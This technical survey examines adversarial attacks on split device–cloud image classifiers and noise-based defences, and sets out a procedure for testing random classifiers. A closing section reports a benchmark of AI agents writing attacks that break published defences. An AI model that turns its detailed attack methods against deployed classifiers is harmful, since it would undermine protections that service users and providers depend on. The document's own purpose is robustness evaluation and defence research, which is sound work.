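Splitting a network between a device and the cloud exposes more of it to attack. An attacker may read or change the features as they travel over the link, or take apart the device that holds the first layers. Researchers have tested attacks that exploit both weaknesses, but on systems without client-side noise. Their results show which attacks a noise defence would have to withstand, but don't measure how well it would work.

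### Changing the features in transit

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker intercepts the features on their way to the cloud and perturbs them. In the white-box tests, the attacker can compute gradients through the cloud's layers. In the query tests, the attacker sees only the scores or labels that the cloud returns for the altered features. Neither the device nor the cloud adds noise.

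They argue from information theory that features are harder to attack than images. Let I(X;Y) be the information that the image X carries about its correct label Y, and I(T;Y) the information that the features T carry. Processing can lose information about the label but can't create any. Zhang and colleagues define the distortion between image and features as the amount lost on the way:

distortion = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y)

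They then compare an attacker who alters the image with one who alters the features, assuming the same distortion in both cases. Suppose a clean image carries 3 bits about the label, an altered image carries 2.8, and the distortion is 0.5. The features of the altered image then carry 2.3 bits, while features altered directly carry 2.5. The same argument applies to any two layers of a network, so they conclude that deeper features are more robust.

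The result depends heavily on that assumption. The distortion leaves out the 0.2 bits that the first attacker had already removed from the image, so at equal distortion that attacker does more damage in total. In practice, an interceptor who could choose any features could send exactly the ones a doctored image would produce, so the interceptor is at least as strong as the image attacker unless the perturbation limit prevents this.

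Mutual information is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. If an attack made a classifier call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, all the answers would be wrong but would still carry full information about the label.

The experiments set the same numerical limit for both attackers, but this doesn't make the distortion equal, because features have no natural scale. If the device multiplied every feature by ten and the cloud divided them by ten on arrival, the classifier and the mutual information would stay the same, but a change of 0.01 to the features would have a tenth of the effect.

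Zhang and colleagues tried to connect the theory to the experiments with a small MNIST network, using five methods of estimating mutual information. Both the estimates and the accuracy generally fell as the limit on the attacker's changes grew. With a limit of 0.05, accuracy was 78.64% when the attacker altered the image and 88.63% when the attacker altered the features. The estimates are only a rough guide. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, but one method, which estimates an upper bound, gave values as high as 27.88.

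The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. The table shows PGD's success rate when it altered either the input image or the features after one of the network's five blocks.

| Network and limit | Image | First block | Third block | Fifth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
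| ResNet152, 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152, 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

The attack was much less successful after the fifth block, but splitting the system there would leave nearly all the computing to the phone. After the third block, PGD still fooled the cloud on more than 93% of pictures at the larger limit, while the Square attack succeeded on about 20%.

### Does compressing the features help?

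Zhang and colleagues argue that a bottleneck, besides saving bandwidth, makes the features more robust, as long as the classifier stays accurate. Their formula for the label information that survives an attack is

I(T_adv;Y) = I*(T;Y) − O(|T| · |Y| / √n)

I* is the ideal amount of information, |T| is the number of different values the features can take, |Y| is the number of labels and n is the number of training examples. The last term comes from a bound on the error in estimating mutual information from n examples. Zhang and colleagues assume, without proving it, that an attack pushes the network to the worst end of that range.

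The formula is also too loose to predict much. ImageNet has 1,000 labels and about 1.28 million training images, so the last term is about 0.9|T|, ignoring constants. The label carries only about 10 bits, so the term exceeds all the available information once |T|, the number of values the features can take, reaches a dozen, and a single 8-bit number can already take 256.

The experiments partly support the idea. A bottleneck with 12 channels lowered ResNet152's clean accuracy only from 78.31% to 77.47%, and attacks on the features became less successful. With three channels, accuracy fell to 70.01%, and most of the attacks were more successful than with 12.

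Zhang and colleagues' comparison of six compression methods is less convincing. They excluded gradient attacks because compression can mask gradients, and used only Square and the label-only attack Triangle. These two were among the three least successful of ten attacks in their earlier test on a network with a bottleneck. The apparent robustness of the bottleneck designs may therefore be due to the choice of attacks. A white-box attacker could use BPDA to get around the masked gradients.

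### Perturbations made from the device's layers

An attacker who has extracted the device's layers may not need access to the link or the cloud. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can compute gradients through those layers but knows nothing about the cloud's layers and never sees the model's predictions. The attacker also has 50 pictures of one target category, such as the tench (a fish), and about 2,000 other pictures. The attacker wants to find a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to almost any picture.

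Rossolini and colleagues train small classifiers on the features at one or more depths to distinguish the target category from everything else. They then adjust the pattern until these classifiers classify other pictures as the target. They scale the gradients from each depth to the same length so that no single layer dominates.

The table shows the accuracy of two full networks on ImageNet with tench as the target and a perturbation limit of 10/255. Networks of these types normally classify more than 70% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

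| Share of the main layers on the device | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 33.13% | 12.25% |
| One half | 28.96% | 15.29% |
| Three quarters | 29.68% | 14.33% |
| All | 22.42% | 10.25% |

The first quarter of MobileNetV2's layers was almost as useful to the attacker as the whole network, so keeping most of a network in the cloud gives little protection against this attack.

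The attack is much worse at producing a particular error. Patterns made from the early layers pushed many pictures towards the same wrong label, but rarely towards the target. Patterns aimed at some categories, such as warthog and crab, caused fewer errors.

These experiments didn't test client-side noise. Although noise on an honest user's device would be added after the perturbation, a small amount seems unlikely to disrupt the pattern, because a pattern that works on thousands of pictures can't depend much on the exact values in any one of them. An attacker who has extracted the device's layers would probably also have its noise generator, and could average over the noise while making the pattern.

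### Substitute models trained on intercepted features

*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who has neither part of the network but can read the features sent between the two parts and has the images that produced them. The attacker could be a customer of the split service who wants to harm other customers. Encrypting the link doesn't help in that case, because the features come from the customer's own device.

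The intercepted message is a plain list of numbers, so the attacker first has to work out its layout. Neighbouring features in an image network tend to be correlated, and the correlations form a pattern that repeats once per row of a feature map. If a message has 16,384 numbers and the pattern repeats every 16, the feature maps are 16 values wide. If they are also square, each holds 256 values, so there are 64 maps. With 512 messages, this method found the correct width in every case tested.

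The attacker then trains a substitute network g, whose first part should reproduce the device's features z, on the loss

½ · ‖g₁(x) − z‖² + ½ · (loss on the final answer)

Here g₁ is the substitute's first part. For the second term, the attacker uses the target's scores or labels if they are available, and the pictures' true labels if not.

The next table shows how much the features helped, measured by the attack success rate within an L2 limit. The attack combined gradients from a VGG16 substitute with up to 100 queries per image to a ResNet56 target for CIFAR-10.

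| What the substitute learned from | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 40.2% | 67.4% |
| Target's scores | 43.5% | 69.6% |
| Features and true labels | 82.6% | 95.7% |
| Features and target's scores | 84.8% | 96.7% |

Once the substitute had learned from the features, the target's scores added little. When the attacker made no queries during the attack, PGD examples made on the substitute transferred to the target 96% of the time with a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 61% for a substitute trained without features.

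The attacker doesn't know where the provider split the network, and a poor guess can weaken the attack. If the target's split is deep and the substitute's is shallow, learning from the features can even make the attack worse than not using them. However, the attacker can train several substitutes on the same intercepted messages and keep the one with the highest clean accuracy, which in these tests tended to be the best for attacks.

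These experiments also had no client-side noise. In theory, zero-mean noise wouldn't mislead the substitute. If the device sends z + n and the noise n is independent of the picture, the expected error is

E‖g₁(x) − (z + n)‖² = ‖g₁(x) − z‖² + E‖n‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the substitute, so the best-fitting features are still the clean ones. Heavy noise could make the clean features harder to learn from a limited number of pictures (the experiments used 5,000), but no one tested this. A dishonest customer could also record the features before the device adds any noise.

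### RobPI adds noise to an encrypted computation

Server-side noise avoids this problem, since the client can't remove it. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) applies it to private inference, in which the client encrypts the input and the server runs the whole network on it without decrypting it. Only the client can decrypt the answer. Because the server can't read the input, it can't filter it or compare it with earlier queries. Xue and colleagues point out that most private inference systems nevertheless assume the client is honest.

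They first devised an attack for a dishonest client who sees the decrypted scores. It tries broad, smooth perturbations first and finer ones later, reducing the step size as it goes. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it produced the chosen wrong label for 94.22% of images in an average of 201.5 queries, compared with 71.56% in an average of 301.6 for Square. But the perturbations were large. Their average L2 size was 4.87, nearly three times what it would be if every colour value changed by 8/255.

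RobPI adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to each output score before the server returns the encrypted result. If the true difference between the scores from two queries is A, the noise reverses its sign with probability

½ − ½ · erf(|A| / 2σ)

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The probability is 47% for a difference of 0.01, 24% for 0.1 and less than 2% for 0.3. The same formula gives the chance that noise reverses the order of two labels whose scores differ by A. On CIFAR-10, the top label usually leads by more than 0.5, which makes that chance at most about 0.02%. The noise can therefore confuse a search that moves in small steps while leaving most ordinary answers unchanged.

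Like other weak noise, it does almost nothing against a finished adversarial example whose wrong label scores well above the others. An attacker might make such an example on a substitute network.

Xue and colleagues add the noise at the output because networks for encrypted data replace the usual activation functions with polynomials such as squaring, which they say shrink input noise. This explanation is incomplete because squaring multiplies any small change near a value a by about 2a, whether the change comes from the noise or from the attacker's test step. It therefore shrinks the attacker's signal along with the input noise, while output noise keeps its full strength.

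They also train the network with noise. Before each pass through the training data, they draw a noise level at random between 0 and 0.25, then add fresh noise of that strength throughout the pass. Their published algorithm adds this noise to the input, although RobPI adds its noise to the output. They aim to make the network less sensitive to noise or to widen the gap between its top two scores.

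The table gives their CIFAR-10 results against the new attack. The input-noise defence is the one Qin and colleagues proposed against query attacks. The last two columns show attack success rates, converted from the published failure rates.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 72.86% | 97.97% | 60.78% |
| Input noise with noisy training | 73.71% | 89.61% | 43.67% |
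| Adversarial training | 67.88% | 50.92% | 13.80% |
| RobPI | 74.10% | 43.83% | 11.96% |
| RobPI with noise training | 74.55% | 36.64% | 8.12% |

The abstract reports that the attack success rate fell by about 91.9%, but the corresponding figure, 91.88%, is the share of attacks that failed to produce the attacker's chosen label. An attacker willing to accept any wrong label still succeeded on more than a third of images, with about 200 queries each. The comparison with adversarial training is also rather weak, because adversarial examples made up only a tenth of the training data and came from a query attack.

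### RobPI and repeated queries

Xue and colleagues tested an attacker who sends each query up to five times and averages the scores. The attacker's success rate at forcing a chosen wrong label rose from 8.12% to 16.48% with three repeats, then fell to 8.02% with five. The success rate at forcing any wrong label peaked at 45.24% with four repeats.

The decline at five repeats occurs because the 300-query limit then allows only 60 steps. A larger budget could change the result, as it did in Byun and colleagues' tests of averaging. With 25 repeats, the standard deviation of the averaged noise falls to 0.02, and the chance of misjudging a difference of 0.1 falls from 24% to about 0.02%. Taking 300 such steps would require 7,500 queries.

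Xue and colleagues propose two countermeasures. One is to give the noise a mean of 3 instead of zero, so that averaging doesn't recover the true scores. They report that this reduced the averaged attack's success rate from 16.48% to 9.26% for a chosen label and from 45.24% to 35.81% for any label. But a constant mean cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another, so the improvement must have another cause, such as chance or a difference in how they applied the noise.

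The other countermeasure adds the noise one layer earlier. This reduced the success rates less, to 14.23% and 40.08%, and lowered clean accuracy by almost four points. If only the final linear layer follows the noise, averaging removes it just as well as before. Neither countermeasure therefore solves the problem of repeated queries.

### Few published defences for on-device models

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers on models that run on phones and other small devices, all peer-reviewed and dating from 2019 to 2025. Six of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addressed such attacks. About half of the defences protected the model from theft.

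The review covers models that run without the cloud, and its search terms included "on-device inference" and "TinyML" but not "split inference", so defences for split systems, such as Arden, were largely outside its scope. It also cites an earlier survey that found adversarial training practical even on microcontrollers. The gap is therefore in the published research on one type of deployment, and doesn't mean that no usable defence exists.

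Some of the attack papers in the review tested real apps. One found that 47% of 1,250 apps were vulnerable to a white-box attack, and another attacked ten apps without access to the models and reported a success rate of 66.60%. Four papers dealt with stealing models, including extracting them from apps. These four papers make it more plausible that an attacker could obtain the layers on the device, as Rossolini and colleagues assume.

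### What outsiders can learn about commercial services

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust to Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested Google's image service with random noise instead of a designed perturbation. They used impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. On ImageNet pictures, corrupting an average of 14.25% of the pixels was enough to change the service's answers, though people could still recognise the pictures. Filtering out the noise before classification mostly restored the original answers.

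This noise was far stronger than the perturbations in most adversarial tests. For a picture with evenly spread pixel values, its L2 norm is about seven times that of changing every value by 8/255. The result is an example of how much noise a deployed classifier could tolerate, but it doesn't describe Google's current service.

None of these studies identifies a commercial service that adds noise to its inputs. When Salman and colleagues tested denoised smoothing on four commercial services, they added the noise themselves, as customers.

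A customer can look for undisclosed noise by sending the same picture many times. If noise changes the service's label with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. A hundred identical answers therefore rule out a p above about 3% with 95% confidence. This test is weak for small noise, which Byun and colleagues found rarely changes the labels of ordinary pictures. Small noise is easier to detect with a picture near a decision boundary, or from scores reported to several decimal places. Even then, identical answers don't rule out noise, because the service could be returning cached results or computing the noise from the picture, so that the same picture always gets the same noise.

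A service that gives varying answers for the same picture doesn't necessarily have a noise defence. The provider may be running several versions of the model, or hardware that rounds numbers differently. If the service returns raw scores, comparing how much they vary for different pictures can give a clue to the cause. Simple output noise, such as RobPI's, has the same spread for every picture, while the effect of input noise depends on how steeply the scores change around each picture.

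Attacking a commercial cloud service can expose a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't show that the service uses a noise defence. The attack could also have failed because of an image filter, a more robust classifier, a query limit or a poor substitute network. To measure how much the noise contributes to robustness, a tester would have to run the same attack with the noise switched off, which only the provider can do.

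## How to measure the robustness of a random classifier

The robust accuracy of a noisy classifier depends on how the tester combines repeated runs, because the classifier may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A classifier without randomness gives the image the same label every time, so one run is enough. A provider that can switch its own noise on and off still has to choose how to combine the noisy runs.

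### Three meanings of robust accuracy

Write p for the probability, over draws of the noise, that the classifier labels a particular attacked image correctly. A tester can turn the values of p for all the test images into at least three figures:

- Average accuracy is the mean of p, which is the share of single answers that are right.
- Majority accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is the most common answer.
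- Survival of n attempts is the mean of pⁿ. If the draws are independent, pⁿ is the chance that an attacker who submits the same image n times never gets a wrong answer.

The table shows three invented classifiers with two labels each.

| Behaviour under attack | Average | Majority | Survival of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80% of images, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
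| Right 80% of the time on every image | 80% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Always right on two-thirds of images, right 40% of the time on the rest | 80% | 67% | 67% |

A tester who classified each image once would report about 80% for all three.

The choice also matters for real defences. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked purification defences on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. They scored the resulting images once with a single noise draw and once with the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 draws. The second score is close to majority accuracy. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on the same defences, replaces part of the usual objective with a substitute.

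| Defence | Attack | One draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | None | 89.00% | 93.33% |
| Continuous diffusion | DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Continuous diffusion | Exact gradients | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion | DiffAttack | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| Discrete diffusion | Exact gradients | 40.20% | 35.29% |

Averaging raised accuracy under DiffAttack, the weaker attack, and lowered it under the stronger attack, which used exact gradients. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the classifier's answer, so this result makes sense if many of DiffAttack's examples fooled the classifier on only a minority of draws, while those made with exact gradients usually fooled it on most.

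*Keep It Real (2025)* reports three accuracy figures for one attack on a diffusion purifier, run on 64 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Accuracy averaged 28.1% (about 18 images) over the last 50 of 100 PGD steps, its lowest value was 21.9% (about 14 images), and an estimate of worst-case accuracy was 14.1% (about 9 images).

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an adversarial example has a 10% chance of fooling a noisy classifier. An attacker who submits it 20 times, with fresh noise each time, succeeds at least once with probability

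1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier, five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give a 99.5% chance. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker doesn't need gradients or scores and only has to notice when an attempt works.

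Researchers measured how repeated attempts affect the accuracy of randomised smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They grouped the copies into votes and compared the results with those of a version that reuses the same noise for every query. As the number of attempts grew, the random version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's, even when each vote used 100 copies. The attacker only resubmitted the test images, so repetition alone caused the decline.

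A vote over 100 copies doesn't solve the problem for images near the decision boundary. If the classifier has two labels and a 55% chance of getting each copy right, the wrong label wins the vote about 13% of the time. Over 20 attempts, the attacker then has a 94% chance of at least one wrong answer.

Fixing the noise stops an attacker who keeps sending the same image, but the attacker can send slightly different images. Fixed noise also removes the protection that fresh noise offers against query attacks, and smoothing's certificate no longer holds if an attacker knows the noise, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. A provider therefore has to weigh the risk that attackers will resubmit a finished adversarial example against the risk that they will search for a new one.

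Retries matter most when queries are cheap and low-risk and a single success is valuable, as with a content filter that lets users upload a rejected picture again. A phone that locks after five failed face scans limits an attacker to five attempts (n = 5). If a service closes an account after one blocked upload, an attacker needs a new account for each attempt.

Other applications need a different measure. When a doctored picture reaches many people whose devices each draw their own noise, average accuracy gives the share of devices that label it correctly. Majority accuracy is more relevant for a doctored road sign, which may have to fool a car in most of the frames its camera records. Survival also assumes independent draws. If the service caches its answers or computes the noise from the picture, resending the same file does not help the attacker, but changing one pixel may be enough to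 get a new draw.

### AutoAttack for random defences

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for each defence. Two of its four parts are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress slows. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

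DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct label's logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change this loss, so a classifier can't weaken this attack just by becoming more confident. The ratio used to get around Random Logit Scaling is also unchanged by this multiplication. The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is the Square attack with 5,000 queries.

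The version for random defences keeps only the two forms of PGD and averages each gradient over 20 noise draws. It leaves out FAB and Square, so a tester who uses only this version runs no query attack.

It also shares the standard version's flaw of accepting an example after one wrong answer, as *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification (2024)* points out. Suppose an attack tries 100 weak examples, each of which fools the classifier on 5% of draws. The chance of at least one wrong answer is 99.4%. If the tester counts that answer as a success, the attack appears to work almost every time on an image the classifier usually gets right. Classifying the accepted example again gives the right label 95% of the time, even though a longer search might have found a much stronger example.

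The error can therefore make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. The 2024 paper proposes classifying each candidate 20 times and keeping the one that is classified correctly least often. With this correction, AutoAttack's results were similar to PGD's with 20 steps and ten draws per gradient. Without it, accuracy was higher.

Du and colleagues warn about the opposite error, in which a tester counts an attack as successful at the first wrong answer and so overstates its strength. This error may explain why the DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% accuracy for the continuous diffusion defence, while Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they ran DiffAttack and averaged over 50 draws.

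### When a transfer attack beats AutoAttack

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit's state is a direction, and neighbouring units pull it towards their own directions. The oscillators start in random states, so the network can classify the same image differently from one run to the next. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

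The table shows its CIFAR-10 results with a limit of 8/255. The AutoAttack figure is an average over five separately trained networks.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack, random version | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

As with thermometer encoding, a transfer attack fooled the network more often than a white-box one, so 70.59% is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the headline figure of 76.63%. The bound would be lower still if AutoAttack fooled the network on any image where the transfer attack failed.

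Square, an attack that uses no gradients, is a weak test of a random classifier because it decides whether to keep each step by comparing noisy outputs. That it did worse than AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence for Habibi and colleagues' claim that their gradients are informative. The success of their transfer attack is evidence against the claim, since it is a recognised sign that the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples. The transfer attack also used a different type of network as its substitute. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, a substitute trained in the same way as the target was far more effective, so another oscillatory network would be an obvious next choice.

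Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower their result, but they still claim a 5.34-point advantage over DiffPure, whose robust accuracy they give as 71.29%. The transfer result is already below 71.29%, and attacks using exact gradients show that DiffPure's robust accuracy is also far lower than reported.

### Why the highest score can select the wrong defence

Any set of attacks gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Two invented defences show how this affects a comparison:

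| Defence | Measured accuracy | True worst-case accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| B | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

A designer who picks the defence with the higher measured score chooses B and gives up 30 points of real robustness. The measured score is the true accuracy plus the gap, so a defence can score well either by being robust or, as noise often does, by making the attack fail.

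Tuning the noise makes it more likely that a defence's robustness will be overestimated. Suppose a designer tries 20 noise settings that all have a true accuracy of 40% under attack, but the attack used for testing overestimates that accuracy by 0 to 30 points, depending on the setting. Choosing the setting with the highest score then selects the one on which the attack works worst. The designer may do this in good faith, and trying more settings makes it more likely that they will find one on which the attack works badly.

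This is a possible problem with the oscillatory network, because Habibi and colleagues tested different settings with AutoAttack, the same attack they used for the main result. Robust accuracy ranged from 0.02% to 77.66% across these settings. They attribute the high scores to a narrow range of settings in which the oscillators resist perturbations, but AutoAttack could also be failing in that range, and the sweep can't distinguish between the two explanations. Two runs with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, a difference they don't explain.

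Rankings have changed in this way in research on model inversion, a privacy attack that uses a trained classifier to reconstruct faces from its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that designers often tested privacy defences with one published attack at its original settings. Smith and colleagues changed that attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the intended person in the reconstructions, so lower figures mean more privacy.

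| Defence | Original attack | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS looked the most private under the original attack but was the worst of these three defences under the stronger attacks. Its training suppresses the gradients that the original attack relies on.

Loose bounds are common in tests of adversarial robustness too. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than ten points lower. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) later applied automatically assembled combinations of attacks to 45 top defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and improved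 on the best known evaluation for 29 of them.

A designer can reduce the problem by leaving at least one strong attack out of the tuning and saving it for the final test. It also makes sense to attack the highest-scoring defence hardest, because an undetected gap there does the most damage.

### A test procedure

A tester can evaluate a noisy classifier in this order:

1. State the adversary. Specify whether the perturbation enters before or after the noise, its size limit, what the attacker knows, and how many queries and final attempts the attacker has. The number of attempts determines which accuracy figure to report.
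2. Attack the whole pipeline, including every filter, noise layer and vote. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the complete defence and adding complications only when it fails, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose.
3. Increase the noise draws per gradient and the number of steps, one at a time, until accuracy stops falling. Then increase both together, since each can hide the benefit of the other.
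4. Add transfer attacks from several substitutes and at least one query attack that averages repeated answers. For each image, keep the strongest example that any attack found.
5. Classify the chosen examples again with fresh noise. If ten candidates each have a 10% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one will succeed on a single draw 65% of the time, so the draws that selected an example can't also provide its score.
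6. Report clean accuracy with the defence on, the chosen measure of robust accuracy, the numbers of draws and steps, and the sampling error.

Step 2 normally takes a lot of memory for diffusion purifiers. Du and colleagues reduce this by storing only the image after each denoising step and recomputing the network's internal values one step at a time as they work backwards. The gradient is exact, and the memory needed for internal values doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the attack takes more computation. DiffPure's designers had reported 70.64% accuracy for the continuous diffusion defence against attacks using approximate gradients. Exact gradients reduced it to 42.75%, with outputs averaged over 50 draws.

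No standard setting is enough for step 3. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used 20 draws per gradient and 100 to 200 steps, a reasonable starting point. But Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand steps for the random transformations they attacked. A plateau can also mean that the attack is stuck. One check is to raise the perturbation limit until any classifier should fail, and see whether this one does.

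### Testing a copy with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers also test a version of the defence that reuses the same noise. Testers then don't need to average over noise draws, and any accuracy that remains can't come from noise changing between attack steps. In their tests, randomised smoothing with fixed noise was about as robust to PGD as the random version once each vote used five noisy copies of the input.

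Lucas and colleagues' results for DiffPure are harder to interpret. With random noise, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy under AutoAttack's form of PGD, and with fixed noise it kept 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and alternating between three matched the fully random version. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from denoising. But an attacker who knew all three patterns could average the gradient over them, so three patterns should be easier to attack than unlimited fresh noise. The match suggests that changing the noise disrupted the attack, and that even the 67% may be too high.

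A fixed copy also allows a partial brute-force check. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six directions in the space of possible perturbations and try a grid of points along them. Nine values in each of six directions give 531,441 points. They then run PGD in the same small space. If PGD misses adversarial examples that the grid found, the gradients are misleading.

They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each search found, out of all those that any search found.

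| Classifier | Grid | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 63% | 91% |

The grid covers only a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space, so it can expose a failing attack but can't show that a classifier is robust.

Habibi and colleagues already have a fixed copy of the oscillatory network, a variant without random starting states. They report 76.81% robust accuracy for it, so the randomness seems to add little. They could have tested this variant with all four parts of the standard AutoAttack, but they used the same version of AutoAttack as for the random network.

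### How many images and draws

Attacks on random defences are expensive, which tempts testers to use few images. *Keep It Real* reports two days on two A100 graphics processors for its successful attack on a purifier. With N images and a measured accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/N)

An accuracy of 28.1% measured on 64 images has a 95% margin of error of 11 percentage points either way. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin is 4.3 points for the 512 images that Lee and Kim used and one point for 10,000. Classifying each image more times reduces the error from the noise but not the error from the choice of images. Testers who compare two defences should attack the same images on both and compare the results image by image, because an unusually easy set would raise both scores.

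Estimating how often a classifier survives many attempts takes more draws per image than estimating its average accuracy. Suppose the classifier labels an attacked image correctly on all 50 test draws. At 95% confidence, its true probability p of labelling the image correctly on a single draw could still be as low as 94%, in which case it would survive 20 attempts only 30% of the time. If an application allows 20 attempts, 50 draws per image are far too few to show that the classifier is safe.

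### AI agents that try to break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they broke. An AI agent automates attacks differently from AutoAttack, because it can read a defence's code and write an attack for that defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents built on large language models do this.

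Their collection contains 75 implementations of defences. Of these, 51 are real research code from 46 papers, the only ones the team could get running out of 211 with public code. The other 24 are simplified versions from a Google course on evaluating robustness. For each defence, the agent gets the code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within the perturbation limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

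In the preliminary version from March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues divided the work into four stages, which were running the defence, making it differentiable, attacking it with one gradient step, and extending the attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at that point, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations. With some random defences, agents failed at the first stage. They had a correct copy of the defence but rejected it because its outputs did not exactly match the original's, although fresh noise makes the outputs differ on every run. Comparing the two over many runs would have avoided the mistake.

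The final version, published later in 2025, gives these shares of defences broken:

| Attacker | Simplified defences | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research implementations. Much of the difficulty comes from old or disorganised code. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The models tested are from 2025, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

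The threshold for a break also misses partial failures. A defence with 80% clean accuracy and a claimed robust accuracy of 70% would count as unbroken if an agent reduced its robust accuracy to 41%. Designers should therefore look at the accuracy itself, after classifying the agent's images again with fresh noise. The March tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer can afford to run several agents before publishing.
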